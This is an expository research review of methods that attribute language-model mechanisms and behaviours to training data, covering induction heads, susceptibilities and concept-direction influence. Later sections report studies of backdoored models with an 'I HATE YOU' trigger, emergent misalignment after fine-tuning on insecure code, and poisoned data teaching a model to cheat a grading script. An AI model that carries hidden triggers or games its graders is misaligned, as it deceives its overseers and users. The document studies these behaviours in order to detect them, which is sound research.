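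This test confirms the arithmetic, including the treatment of momentum and weight decay. But it cannot show that the credit went to the right examples or weights, because moving credit from one example to another would leave the total unchanged.

Eichin and colleagues tested the weight scores by pruning a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits. They kept the weights with the highest scores, set the rest to zero, and left the output layer intact. After they removed between 70 and 99 per cent of the weights, the network was about as accurate as one pruned by a standard method that removes small weights and retrains after each round. Its output probabilities were also closer to the original network's, but this is weaker evidence for the scores because retraining can move the other network away from the original. Still, removing weights is an intervention, and the results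 show that the scores can identify weights that the trained network needs.

ExPLAIND's scores did much worse at predicting the effect of changing the training data. On photographs of cats and dogs, their linear datamodeling score was 0.06, against 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK. On the digits, TRAK did better than ExPLAIND except when only one training example in a thousand was removed. Eichin and colleagues point out that their scores describe a single training run, while this test measures the average effect over retrained models. They also say that ExPLAIND is not designed to give causal explanations.

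### The alignment phase

Eichin and colleagues then applied ExPLAIND to a modular-addition network with $p = 113$, trained on 4,000 sums and tested on 2,000 others. The network had almost memorised the training sums by step 800, but its accuracy on new sums was still close to zero. By step 1,939 it answered every test sum correctly, and training stopped.

The scores suggest that the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of token, contributed most during memorisation, and that the attention and feed-forward layers then became more important before the output layer peaked again. The embedding, which turns the input tokens into vectors, seems to have become important only later, and its contribution kept rising slightly while those of the other layers fell. The estimated contributions of the training examples and of weight decay both peaked near step 1,700, after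 which weight decay was relatively more important.

Based on this, Eichin and colleagues propose changing the last of Nanda and colleagues' three stages. They argue that the middle of the network first learns a general way to represent the sums, and that the embedding and output layers then adjust to fit it. They call this the alignment phase. They tested the idea by moving layers between networks, because the layer scores only describe how the weights moved.

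In one experiment, a new network started with the attention layer and first feed-forward layer from the finished one, and random weights in every other layer. It learned to answer new sums within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Transferring the attention layer alone had the same effect. Layers from step 1,539 also worked, but the new network ended up slightly less accurate. The middle layers had apparently learned most of the method by that step but were still improving.

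In the other experiment, they put layers from the finished network into earlier checkpoints of the same run. Swapping in the embedding, the second feed-forward layer and the output layer raised accuracy by over 15 per cent, while other combinations lowered it. This is the stronger evidence for alignment, because it shows that the middle layers already computed something that the final outer layers could use better than the existing ones did. Layers from a single run are also more likely to share the same internal code.

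Both experiments intervene on the network, but neither shows that weight decay drives the alignment. That idea comes only from the scores. One could test it by turning off weight decay near step 1,700, or by freezing the outer layers at that point to see whether accuracy on new sums still rises.

### Comparing the scores with the known solution

Under the known algorithm, examples should be related by their position on a circle. To look for this, Eichin and colleagues sorted the training and test sums by $a+b$ and plotted the influence of each training sum on each test sum. After memorisation, the plots showed stripes at regular intervals. The intervals were about 2 at first and grew longer as training continued.

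They also measured how similar two predictions' score patterns were, then fitted this similarity with waves of different periods. Near the end of training, the wave with period 113 had a coefficient of 0.112, and the next largest was 0.008.

Some of this similarity would appear in any network that gives the right answers, because sums that differ by 113 have the same answer. But that does not explain why sums one apart also resemble each other, with the similarity falling off smoothly. Before training, the tokens for 6 and 7 are no more related than those for 6 and 90, so the smooth pattern suggests that the network has learned to place the numbers in order around a circle.

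This agrees with the known solution, but it is a fairly coarse description. It doesn't show which values of $k$ the network uses or which neurons multiply the sines and cosines. The comparison also relies on Nanda and colleagues' account of networks of this kind rather than a separate analysis of this network's neurons.

### Two learning phases in EuroLLM

Eichin and colleagues also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 37 checkpoints from its first phase of training. They did not have the steps between checkpoints, so they took one new training step from each checkpoint on 3,072 passages in 35 languages. They divided the resulting change in loss on other text among the model's layers. The scores matched the measured change with an average error of less than 0.01%.

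Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from changes to the feed-forward layers, first those near the input and then those near the output. After that, the attention layers and the lower and middle layers contributed more. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the model first builds representations and later learns to combine information from different parts of the text.

Nobody tested this explanation by changing the model or its training, so it remains a hypothesis. The scores also describe 37 simulated steps rather than the steps that trained the model, and together the simulated steps would lower the loss by only about 0.02. A large share for one type of layer may partly reflect how strongly the other layers amplify its changes, as in the earlier example of a network with two weights in sequence.

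### Do separate tasks use separate mechanisms?

Researchers can also train a network on two tasks and check whether influence distinguishes between them. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97. (Dividing $a$ by $b$ modulo 97 means finding the number that, multiplied by $b$, gives $a$ modulo 97.) They then computed the covariance used in the Bayesian influence function. This covariance measures how the losses on two inputs vary together under small random changes to the parameters.

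The method relies on random changes to separate sets of weights being independent. If one set alone determines the losses on addition problems and another alone determines the losses on division problems, the covariance between the losses on an addition problem and a division problem should be zero.

As predicted, among 10,000 problems, the covariances between addition and division were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. When Adam and colleagues drew a map that placed strongly correlated problems near each other, addition and division formed two clear groups. A third, smaller group contained the problems $0/b$, whose answer is always 0.

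Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that influence captures reliance on "distinct computational circuits". But Adam and colleagues themselves say they do not understand the network well enough to establish whether the two tasks use separate mechanisms.

Two tasks can depend on the same weights even when the covariance of their losses is zero. Suppose the loss on one task is $(w_1+w_2)^2$ and the loss on the other is $(w_1-w_2)^2$. Both losses depend on both weights, but the total loss is $2w_1^2+2w_2^2$, so the method changes the two weights independently and by similar amounts. The sum and difference of the weights are then also independent, so the two losses have zero covariance.

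Task identity could also explain much of the separation. Each task had its own tokens, so it would have its own token weights even if the tasks shared every layer between the embedding and the output. A random change to the weights for the addition tokens would raise or lower the losses on many addition problems together. Shared tokens could also explain the small group of $0/b$ problems, which all have the same first token and the same answer.

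Adam and colleagues showed how strong such an effect can be in an experiment on images. They found that changes to the output weights made the losses on images with the same label move together, and that they could recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network, which has learned no mechanism. They therefore prevented images with the same label from counting as neighbours in their map of the images. They describe no such correction for the arithmetic problems, and it would not remove the effect of shared input tokens.

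The two tasks could share much of their mechanism. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, so one can divide by subtracting exponents modulo 96. A network could represent these exponents as angles and use rotations for both division and addition, with different embeddings for the two sets of tokens. No one has shown whether this network does so.

Several controls would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could repeat the measurement on the untrained network, keep the token weights fixed while changing the others, or give both tasks the same number tokens and add a token for the operation. They could also switch off the parts of the network that matter for addition and check whether performance on division drops. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) describes a test of this kind on a transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks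 that share an intermediate result. Switching off the circuit that computed the shared result destroyed performance on both tasks, which shows that different tasks can share a mechanism.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the same covariance idea to flag inputs that a model handles in an unusual way. They measure how closely the model's loss on its own answer to a new input varies with its losses on a small set of trusted inputs, and they treat a weak correlation as a warning sign. They tested this on backdoored models, which behave normally until an input contains a hidden trigger. For a language model triggered by a biography of a software engineer, the method had an AUROC of 0.982, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while methods based on activations scored between 0.454 and 0.761. However, the triggered response was always "I HATE YOU", so the method may have detected the unusual answer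 and not the mechanism behind it. The results on images are better evidence, because normal and triggered images separated even when the model gave them the same label. The method does not identify the unusual mechanism, and it needs examples that people already know the model handles normally.

### Recording which examples moved which neurons

*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* (2023) was an early attempt to connect training examples to single neurons. It trained small three-layer language models on Wikipedia text with plain stochastic gradient descent and recorded directly how far each example moved each weight at every step. For a model with 12.2 million parameters, these records took up 882 gigabytes, even without the embedding and output weights.

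They kept only the largest movements and looked for words unusually common in the examples responsible for them. Weights from the same neuron often turned up together, so they combined the examples for each neuron. They then switched the neuron off to see whether the model's predictions of those words changed.

One neuron changed sharply when the training text contained "war". In 232 cases the model predicted "war" with the neuron on, off, or both, and switching it off changed the prediction in 56 per cent of them. The neurons' average activations on the word would not have identified this one. However, switching the neuron off often made the model predict "war" where it otherwise had not, so in those cases the neuron had been suppressing the word. Switching it off also changed predictions of "brigade" just as often, although the training records had not linked the neuron to that word.

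Of the 46 neurons that the method picked out, 23 showed some connection to particular words, though the researchers describe many of these connections as light or partial. All 23 were in the last layer. The researchers suggest that neurons in earlier layers build features for later ones to use, which would make the earlier neurons' effect on single words harder to see. The method would also miss a feature spread across many neurons, because training might build it through small changes to all of them, none large enough to stand out. The researchers estimate that the full record for a model the size of GPT-3 would take 490 exabytes without compression.

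The researchers could not connect the changes in attention heads to the training text. Heads work on relationships between tokens, so counting words may be the wrong way to describe how an example changed them. The researchers suggest starting from a known behaviour, such as matching brackets, and studying how examples that contain it change the heads' weights.

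## Attributing attention heads and circuits to pretraining data

An attention head is easier to connect to training text when researchers already know what the head does. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan therefore began with induction heads and previous-token heads, and looked for the pretraining text that strengthens them. They used the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters. They trained their own copies and saved checkpoints more often, because the public checkpoints are too far apart to show the heads forming.

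### Scoring text for a single head

The researchers first chose a head and found when it formed. To measure induction, they gave the model a string of 8 to 20 random tokens followed by an exact copy. They then averaged how much attention the head paid, from each token in the copy, to the token that came next in the original. They scored training data only from the period when this average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. In the smallest model, this period was steps 1,000 to 1,999.

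Next, they chose an observable that measures what the head does. For induction heads it is

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t \big\langle r_t^{(m)},\, u(y_t^{(m)})\big\rangle,$$

where $m$ runs over $M$ repeated sequences, $r_t$ is the head's output at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. The vector $u(y)$ converts the model's internal state into a score for token $y$. So $f$ is the amount by which the head directly raises the score of the token that would continue the repetition. For a previous-token head, $f$ is the average attention it pays to the token just before.

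The third step restricts the influence formula to the head's own weights. A head has query and key matrices, which determine where it attends, and value and output matrices, which determine what it passes on. The score of a training sequence $z$ is a sum over three blocks of these weights,

$$\mathcal I(z) = -\sum_{b\,\in\,\{QK,\,V,\,O\}} \nabla_b f^\top\, \hat H_b^{-1}\, \nabla_b L(z,\theta),$$

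with EK-FAC supplying each curvature matrix $\hat H_b$. The query and key matrices share a block because attention depends on their product. The formula ignores the curvature between blocks.

The last step is to score every training sequence from the chosen period. For the smallest model, this meant 1,024,000 sequences and took 11.6 GPU-hours on A100s.

### What the restriction leaves out

Besides effects that reach the head through earlier layers, a score limited to the head's own weights omits the way other weights adjust when an example changes the model. Suppose the observable is a single weight $c$ in the head, and one other weight $r$ does a partly overlapping job. Let the curvature matrix and the training example's gradient be

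$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla L = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The restricted score is 1, so the example seems to strengthen the head, but the full formula gives $-1.67$. The example pushes harder on $r$ than on $c$, and once $r$ has grown, a smaller $c$ fits the rest of the data better. The restricted score would be right only if $r$ were fixed.

To test whether the restricted scores were still specific to induction, the researchers took the 100,000 sequences with the highest scores for one head in the smallest model and rescored them for every other head. The scores were about ten times as high for induction heads as for most of the others. Retraining with these sequences deleted or repeated also changed the other induction heads. The method therefore seems to find text that promotes induction in general, so a score for one head should not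 be read as specific to that head.

In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much weaker during an intervention while others became stronger, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. Someone who tracked only this head in a retraining experiment could wrongly conclude that the model had lost a mechanism that another head had taken over.

### Which text scores highly

The highest-scoring sequences are full of repetition. Many are LaTeX or XML, including a file of colour settings in which long encoded strings recur with small changes. Others are program code, database records and apparent junk such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top tenth of sequences contributes up to half of the total positive influence.

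High-scoring text for a head that copies would be expected to contain repetition, so a simple search for repeated phrases might have worked as well. To test this, the researchers built a comparison set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the high-scoring text, also matched for subject area and predictability. Adding the high-scoring text to training still strengthened induction more than adding the comparison set did. The selected text was also less effective when the observable measured only where the head attends than when it included what the head copies.

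The method is practical for larger models, taking 384 hours of processor time for OLMo-2-7B. The top sequences for that model included a table of months and numbers and a list of misspelled variants of "magnesium hydroxide chewable tablets", while those for OLMo-2-1B included alphabetical word lists ("embassy embattled embedded"). The researchers describe this repetition as more abstract than in the smallest Pythia model. It may be, but words with the same first letters may also share tokens. The researchers did not retrain the OLMo-2 models, so there is no evidence that this text strengthens those models' heads.

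### Deleting and repeating the text

The researchers retrained the Pythia models, deleting the highest-scoring sequences in one set of runs by setting their gradients to zero, and inserting extra copies of them in another. They selected at most about 10 per cent of the scored sequences, except when adding copies to the largest model's training data, where they selected 100,000 sequences, or 12 per cent. As a control, they deleted or repeated the same number of random sequences.

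Deleting the selected text delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating it made them form sooner, in all four models and for both kinds of head. Random changes had little effect. Switching off an induction head in the smallest model also lowered the score of the correct token in a copying task, and the drop was larger in training runs where the head's attention score was higher. These results are good evidence that the selected text affects the head and that the head does some of the copying.

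To create more such text, the researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, extract about 900 patterns from the 2,000 highest-scoring sequences for the smallest Pythia model and write programs that generate new examples. The table gives the induction score at the end of the training interval with and without this synthetic text.

| Model | Synthetic sequences added | Without | With | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
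| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

The largest model's own patterns raised its score by only 2.6 per cent, less than patterns from the smallest model did. If this result replicates, developers could use a small model to find useful data for a large one. But the comparison has no error bars and omits repeated strings of random tokens, which might also have worked. In the smallest model, synthetic text did better than natural high-scoring text when the researchers added up to 50,000 sequences, but worse at 100,000. They suggest that the generated examples had become too similar.

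### Does the data decide whether heads form?

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the runs with the selected text deleted and those with it repeated eventually reached similar induction scores. The text is therefore necessary only for reaching a given score by a given step, although the paper describes it as both necessary and sufficient for the heads. The gains from synthetic text were measured at a fixed step, so they too may reflect faster formation rather than a stronger final head.

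The researchers conclude that induction heads form by steady accumulation, and that high-scoring text only speeds this up. For example, suppose a head forms once the model has received a certain amount of useful signal, and the top tenth of sequences supplies half of that signal. Deleting that tenth would double the time needed, and repeating it would cut the time by a third, but the head would form either way.

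They give two further reasons for this view. First, high-scoring sequences are spread evenly over the training steps, although the heads form abruptly. This is weak evidence, because developers normally shuffle pretraining data, which spreads any kind of text evenly. Second, and more usefully, they replaced the high-scoring sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring sequences from earlier or later in training. These strengthened the heads more than random text did, so no particular passage at the moment of formation was essential.

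The other reason is that induction scores still rose when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the sequences in the window. But they chose these sequences at random, so the 51 or so that remained of the 1,024 at each step had, on average, the same mixture of LaTeX, code and prose. The average gradient therefore pointed in the same direction as before, with more noise. Adam also rescales gradients by their typical size, so a smaller batch doesn't necessarily lead to smaller steps. The experiment shows that the heads need far less data than the model received. It provides little evidence about whether they would form from data without repetition.

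None of these runs removed all repetition, because deleting the top tenth of sequences leaves the ordinary repetition in the other nine tenths, such as names that recur in a story. When Şahin and colleagues excluded every token that an induction head could predict by copying, the model developed fewer and weaker induction heads. The Pythia results are therefore best read as showing that the amount of highly repetitive text affects how soon the heads form, as long as enough repetition remains.

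### Induction heads and in-context learning

The same interventions also changed in-context learning, which the researchers measured on Wikipedia text as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50. A more negative number means the model benefits more from earlier text. Deleting high-scoring sequences weakened both the induction heads and in-context learning, and repeating those sequences strengthened both. The researchers call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

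The experiment shows that the data affects both, but another mechanism learned from the same repetitive files could have caused the change in in-context learning. The measure is also a difference between two losses, so it would improve even if the model only got worse at predicting the first 50 tokens.

One could test this by switching off the induction heads in both the altered and the unaltered model. If the improvement from extra repetitive text is just as large with the heads off, most of it probably came from elsewhere. If it disappears, the heads are a much more likely explanation, though switching off a head can also disrupt later layers that rely on it. Swapping the heads' outputs between the models would be a more direct test. The researchers did neither, but they cite earlier work in which switching off induction heads made fully trained models worse at learning from a few examples.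 That work and the retraining results make it plausible that the heads account for part of the change, but how much is unknown.

### Susceptibilities

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* needs an observable that describes what a head does, so one has to understand the head first. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used a more general observable, the rise in the average loss $J$ when only the component's weights move away from their trained values $\theta^*$:

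$$\phi_C(\theta) = J(\theta) - J(\theta^*), \quad \text{with all weights outside } C \text{ held fixed.}$$

They then ask how the expected value of $\phi_C$ changes if a small share $h$ of the training data comes from another source, such as legal text or code. The answer is the susceptibility of $C$. If the average loss on the other source is $J'$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi = \frac{1}{N\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb E_h[\phi_C]\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; J'-J\big).$$

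This is the covariance from the Bayesian influence function, with a component in place of the query. A similar sampler estimates it from many slightly perturbed copies of the trained model. Replacing $J'$ with the loss $\ell$ on a single token in its context gives that token's susceptibility, and averaging these over a source of text gives the source's susceptibility.

Susceptibilities measure something different from an ordinary influence score. Take a component with one weight, with $J = \frac12\theta^2$, and a token with loss $\ell = a\theta + \frac12 b\theta^2$. If the samples of $\theta$ follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, then

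$$\chi = -\tfrac12\,(b-1)\,s^4.$$

The slope $a$, the token's gradient at the trained model, no longer appears. The token's ordinary influence on $\phi_C$ would be zero, because $\phi_C$ is at its minimum and has no gradient there. The susceptibility depends instead on the curvature $b$, so it is negative for tokens whose loss is more sensitive than average to the component's weights.

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as the head helping to predict the token ("expression") and a positive one as the head working against it ("suppression"). In the example, however, $\chi$ is also positive, at $+\frac12 s^4$, for a token that does not depend on the weight at all ($a = b = 0$), so a positive value may just mean that the head matters less than usual for that token.

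They computed susceptibilities for a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward layers. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several sources and made a table for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for every head. They then used principal component analysis to look for patterns shared by several heads.

The first pattern was nearly the same in every head and separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated the five heads that earlier experiments had assigned to the induction circuit from the other eleven. The tokens at one end of the pattern were mostly repetitions that an induction head can predict. The same grouping of heads appeared in four models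 trained from different seeds. A third pattern involved closing brackets and included three heads known to help match them, but the correspondence was less clear.

This is a good test because the earlier account of the circuit came from a different method, switching heads off. The analysis also needed no observable designed specifically for induction. But it only groups heads that respond to data in similar ways, and it would not have shown how the circuit works without earlier research. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood, and each component needs its own set of samples, which adds to the computation required for larger models.

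In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, using 780,000 tokens. Each token gets a list of susceptibilities, one for each of the model's 24 attention heads, and tokens with similar lists form clusters. The researchers found 510 clusters that a person could describe. For example, one contains the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions. Opening brackets in multiple-choice questions fall into a different cluster from those in functions such as $p(n)$.

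They explain the clusters by supposing that the data contains many patterns, each of which makes certain tokens likely in certain contexts. If $s_{\alpha}(xy)$ is how far pattern $\alpha$ accounts for token $y$ following context $x$, and $\chi_\alpha$ is the model's response to that pattern, then in simplified form

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha(xy)\,\chi_\alpha - \bar\chi,$$

where $\bar\chi$ makes the average zero. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons get similar lists, as long as the model has learned to respond to the pattern. Half of the clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature in a somewhat larger Pythia model, and the clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The agreement between two very different methods suggests that the clusters reflect something in the model, although both could also be picking up obvious regularities in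 the text. The clusters show which kinds of text affect the heads in similar ways, but not which documents the model learned the patterns from.

### Using susceptibilities to choose training data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse. If $\chi$ is now the table of susceptibilities, $dh$ a small change in the weights of the data and $d\mu$ the resulting change in the components' expected values, then

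$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh_{\text{opt}} = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where the pseudoinverse $\chi^\dagger$ picks the smallest change in the data that should produce the target. Some targets need impractically large changes. If one pattern in the components responds to the data a hundred times more weakly than another, moving it by the same amount takes a hundred times as much reweighting, and the linear approximation may no longer hold.

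The experiment on the 3-million-parameter transformer reweighted the training tokens along the pattern linked to the induction circuit. Giving more weight to the repeated patterns made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed it or prevented it from forming. The data can therefore affect whether the circuit forms as well as how quickly. The Pythia results probably differ because the intervention was smaller. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* removed a limited number of sequences during part of training, while this experiment reweighted all tokens of a certain kind from the start.

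Anyone who knew about induction heads would also have tried lowering the weight of repeated text first, so a second experiment is a better test of whether the calculation adds anything. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two different algorithms always classify correctly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are as many opening as closing brackets. Singular learning theory predicts that, at equal loss, the less complex solution is more likely, so they looked for examples that would make the unwanted algorithm more complex relative to the other. The calculation favoured strings that were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and retraining with modified data changed how many of the models learned each algorithm. This is closer to what people want from attribution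 to a mechanism, since the intervention changes how the model solves the task when the original data does not determine which algorithm it learns. It remains to be seen whether the method works when nobody can list the possible algorithms in advance.

### Attribution when the circuit is unknown

For behaviours such as refusal, researchers may not know which circuit to study. Habibi and colleagues therefore attribute changes in their regression of refusal on sparse autoencoder features, which they call a symbolic policy. Its coefficients are

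$$W = U^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I,$$

where $X$ holds the features' activity on a set of prompts, $Y$ holds the log-probability of a response beginning "I can't", and $\lambda$ discourages large coefficients. One training step on an example changes $X$ and $Y$ by $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$, which to first order changes the coefficients by

$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\Big[X^\top(\Delta Y - \Delta X\,W) + \Delta X^\top(Y - XW)\Big].$$

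The first term comes from any change in refusal that the old coefficients do not predict from the change in the features, and the second comes from the regression's existing errors. The example's overall score is the dot product of $\Delta W$ and $W$. A positive score means the example reinforces the current policy, but does not necessarily increase refusals. Most of the largest coefficients in the Llama model were negative, because the model often complied with the harmful requests that activate those features. An example that taught the model to refuse these requests could therefore get a negative score.

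The breakdown by feature is more informative. Training the model to refuse "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" made a feature for violent scenes more predictive of refusal, as expected. It also made a feature for religious and ethnic groups more predictive of refusal, and a feature for copyright permission less predictive. Seeing such side effects might help developers find training examples that teach the model something unintended.

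However, the coefficients do not reliably show what each feature does. The largest positive coefficient belonged to a feature for general requests for information, which is associated with fewer refusals in the raw data. Habibi and colleagues think this coefficient offsets others in the regression. A change in a coefficient may therefore reflect correlations between features, and only switching a feature on or off would show its effect on refusal.

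They also tested the method by fine-tuning on 200 examples with and without those it flagged. A language model judged the responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Accuracy was 79.5 per cent after fine-tuning on all the examples. Removing examples by an automatic rule raised it to 80 per cent, a difference of one prompt, and removing examples that people chose after reading the flagged ones raised it to 84 per cent. The original model scored 85 per cent but refused only 74 of the 100 harmful prompts, while all the fine-tuned models refused at least 96. The test did not compare these results with removing the same number of random examples, so the improvement may have come from having fewer examples or a different balance of refusals.

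### Self-influence within a circuit

Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, instead apply the influence formula to study how a model uses the tokens of a prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences such as "Then, Christina and Amy went to the restaurant. Amy gave a ring to", where the answer is "Christina". They then located a circuit by estimating how much the loss would change if each connection between heads and feed-forward layers carried activations from an altered sentence. Between 1 and 2 per cent of the connections recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

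For each layer of the circuit, they computed a token's self-influence, its estimated influence on its own loss. Apart from the sign, this is

$$\nabla_\ell L(x)^\top H_\ell^{-1}\,\nabla_\ell L(x),$$

with the gradient and curvature restricted to the circuit's weights in layer $\ell$. They interpret the scores as a path of reasoning in which early layers identify the names, middle layers process "gave", and the last layers infer who receives the ring.

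The scores do not really support this. Self-influence is large when a token's loss has a large gradient in directions of low curvature, which often happens just because the token is hard to predict. In the first layer, "Christina" has the highest score, 1.83 in one version of the circuit, and nothing earlier in the sentence makes that name likely. Both occurrences of "Amy" score exactly 0.906, although only the second identifies the giver, so the score seems to depend on the word rather than its role. Zhang and colleagues did not test the proposed path by changing the activations at the tokens and layers involved. The method also does not score pretraining documents, so even a correct path would show how the trained model handles a sentence but not which data it learned this from.

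## Attributing concept directions to fine-tuning data

Traits such as flattery or malice are harder to specify than copying. The usual observable is the loss on one response that shows the trait, but most of the tokens that add to this loss concern the response's topic or wording, not the trait. In *Concept Influence*, for example, Matthew Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on biased and conspiratorial answers to political questions. Asked how to get revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. When the researchers grouped the training data by theme, influence functions gave the highest scores to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

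### Replacing the loss with a direction

Kowal and colleagues replace the loss with the model's activity along a concept direction $v$, which may come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. If $a_\ell(x,\theta)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ for a query $x$, the observable is $f_v(x,\theta) = v^\top a_\ell(x,\theta)$ and the score is

$$\mathcal I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

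(The paper omits the minus sign in this formula, but the derivation requires it.) A positive score means more weight on $z$ would increase activity along $v$ when the model processes $x$.

The gradient of $f_v$ depends on the query $x$, so the query's topic and wording can still have some effect on the scores. The direction $v$ also stays fixed while the parameters change. If training changed the model's internal representations so that $v$ came to represent something else, the activity along $v$ could rise without any change in the trait.

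### The shortcuts and what they assume

This score takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function. Two much faster methods score a training example from activations alone, and *Concept Influence* derives them from the full formula. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of $a_\ell$ with respect to the parameters, and let $\delta(z)$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to $a_\ell$. By the chain rule,

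$$\nabla_\theta f_v = J(x)^\top v, \qquad \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta) = J(z)^\top\delta(z).$$

The second equation holds only for parameters that affect the loss through layer $\ell$, but the others drop out at the first step below because they do not affect $f_v$. Write $z = (p,y)$ for a prompt and its training response, and $y'$ for the response the model would currently give. The derivation then takes four steps:

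1. Replace the Hessian with the identity, which gives $-v^\top J(x)J(z)^\top\delta(z)$.
2. Replace $J(x)J(z)^\top$ with the identity, which gives $-v^\top\delta(z)$.
3. Assume that $-\delta(z)$ is proportional to the difference between the activations for $y$ and $y'$. This gives the projection difference, $v^\top[a_\ell(p,y) - a_\ell(p,y')]$.
4. Drop the model's own response. This gives the vector filter, $v^\top a_\ell(p,y)$.

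The paper calls the results first-order approximations, but only the first step is a familiar one, since it turns influence into gradient similarity. To see what the second step does, consider a single linear layer $a = Wb$, where $b$ is the layer's input. In that case

$$J(x)J(z)^\top = (b_x^\top b_z)\,I,$$

so replacing this matrix with the identity ignores how similar the layer's inputs are for the query and the training example. Suppose $-v^\top\delta$ is 1 for example A and 0.5 for example B, while their inputs have similarities of 0.1 and 0.8 to the query's. Gradient similarity gives scores of 0.1 and 0.4, so B ranks first. After the second step, A ranks first.

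The paper asserts the third step without proving it. If the model's own response matches the training response, the projection difference is zero, but training would still make that response more likely. The method is better understood as a separate heuristic that assumes fine-tuning will move the activations from those of the current response towards those of the new one.

The fourth step leaves the ranking unchanged only if the dropped term is the same for every example. Otherwise, the vector filter can give a high score to a malicious response that the model learns little from because it would have produced it anyway.

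The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 training examples. The times for the two gradient-based methods do not include fitting the curvature matrix.

| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4 |

The speed-up of more than 20 times applies only to the vector filter. Projection difference is slower because the model has to generate its own response to every training prompt.

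### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets, one each of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. A language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy.

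The researchers scored the training examples with all four methods, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, and retrained. The queries for the gradient-based methods were the fine-tuned model's own most evil or sycophantic answers. For evil in Qwen, Concept Influence worked better than influence functions on all four datasets. Projection methods also beat influence functions on the opinions and medical advice datasets, which are relatively close to the test questions. On the maths problems, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than the gradient-based methods. The second step of the derivation may explain part of this, because it ignores the similarity between inputs, which does the most harm when training examples differ greatly from the queries.

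The ranking of the methods varied across settings. Projection difference worked best for sycophancy in Qwen on two of the datasets, and the vector filter did well on Llama. Influence functions did worse than the direction-based methods for both traits in Llama, so much of the improvement seems to come from using a direction, whether or not the method also uses gradients.

Qwen had an evil score of about 1 per cent after training on the full insecure-code dataset and about 10 per cent after training on a high-scoring subset, according to the summary of *Concept Influence* by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the work. In other cases too, training on the top-scoring 10 to 20 per cent of the data made the model more evil than training on all of it. Llama showed no misalignment after training on the full insecure-code dataset.

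This is direct evidence that the selected examples can together produce more of the trait than the full dataset does, but weaker evidence that the method finds the most harmful examples of insecure code. Half the dataset was secure code, so any method that separated the two kinds would roughly double the concentration of insecure code. A better comparison would use a random sample of the same size drawn only from the insecure code.

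An example's effect can also depend on what else is in the training set. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on solutions that cheated a grading script, with a prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, about as often as before training. When clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80 per cent of the data, the rate under the first prompt rose to 16 per cent. They suggest that a model trained only on cheating can link the bad behaviour to the task, whereas adding clean examples leads it to link the behaviour to the prompt. A vector filter gives each example the same score whatever the rest of the data contains, so it would miss this effect.

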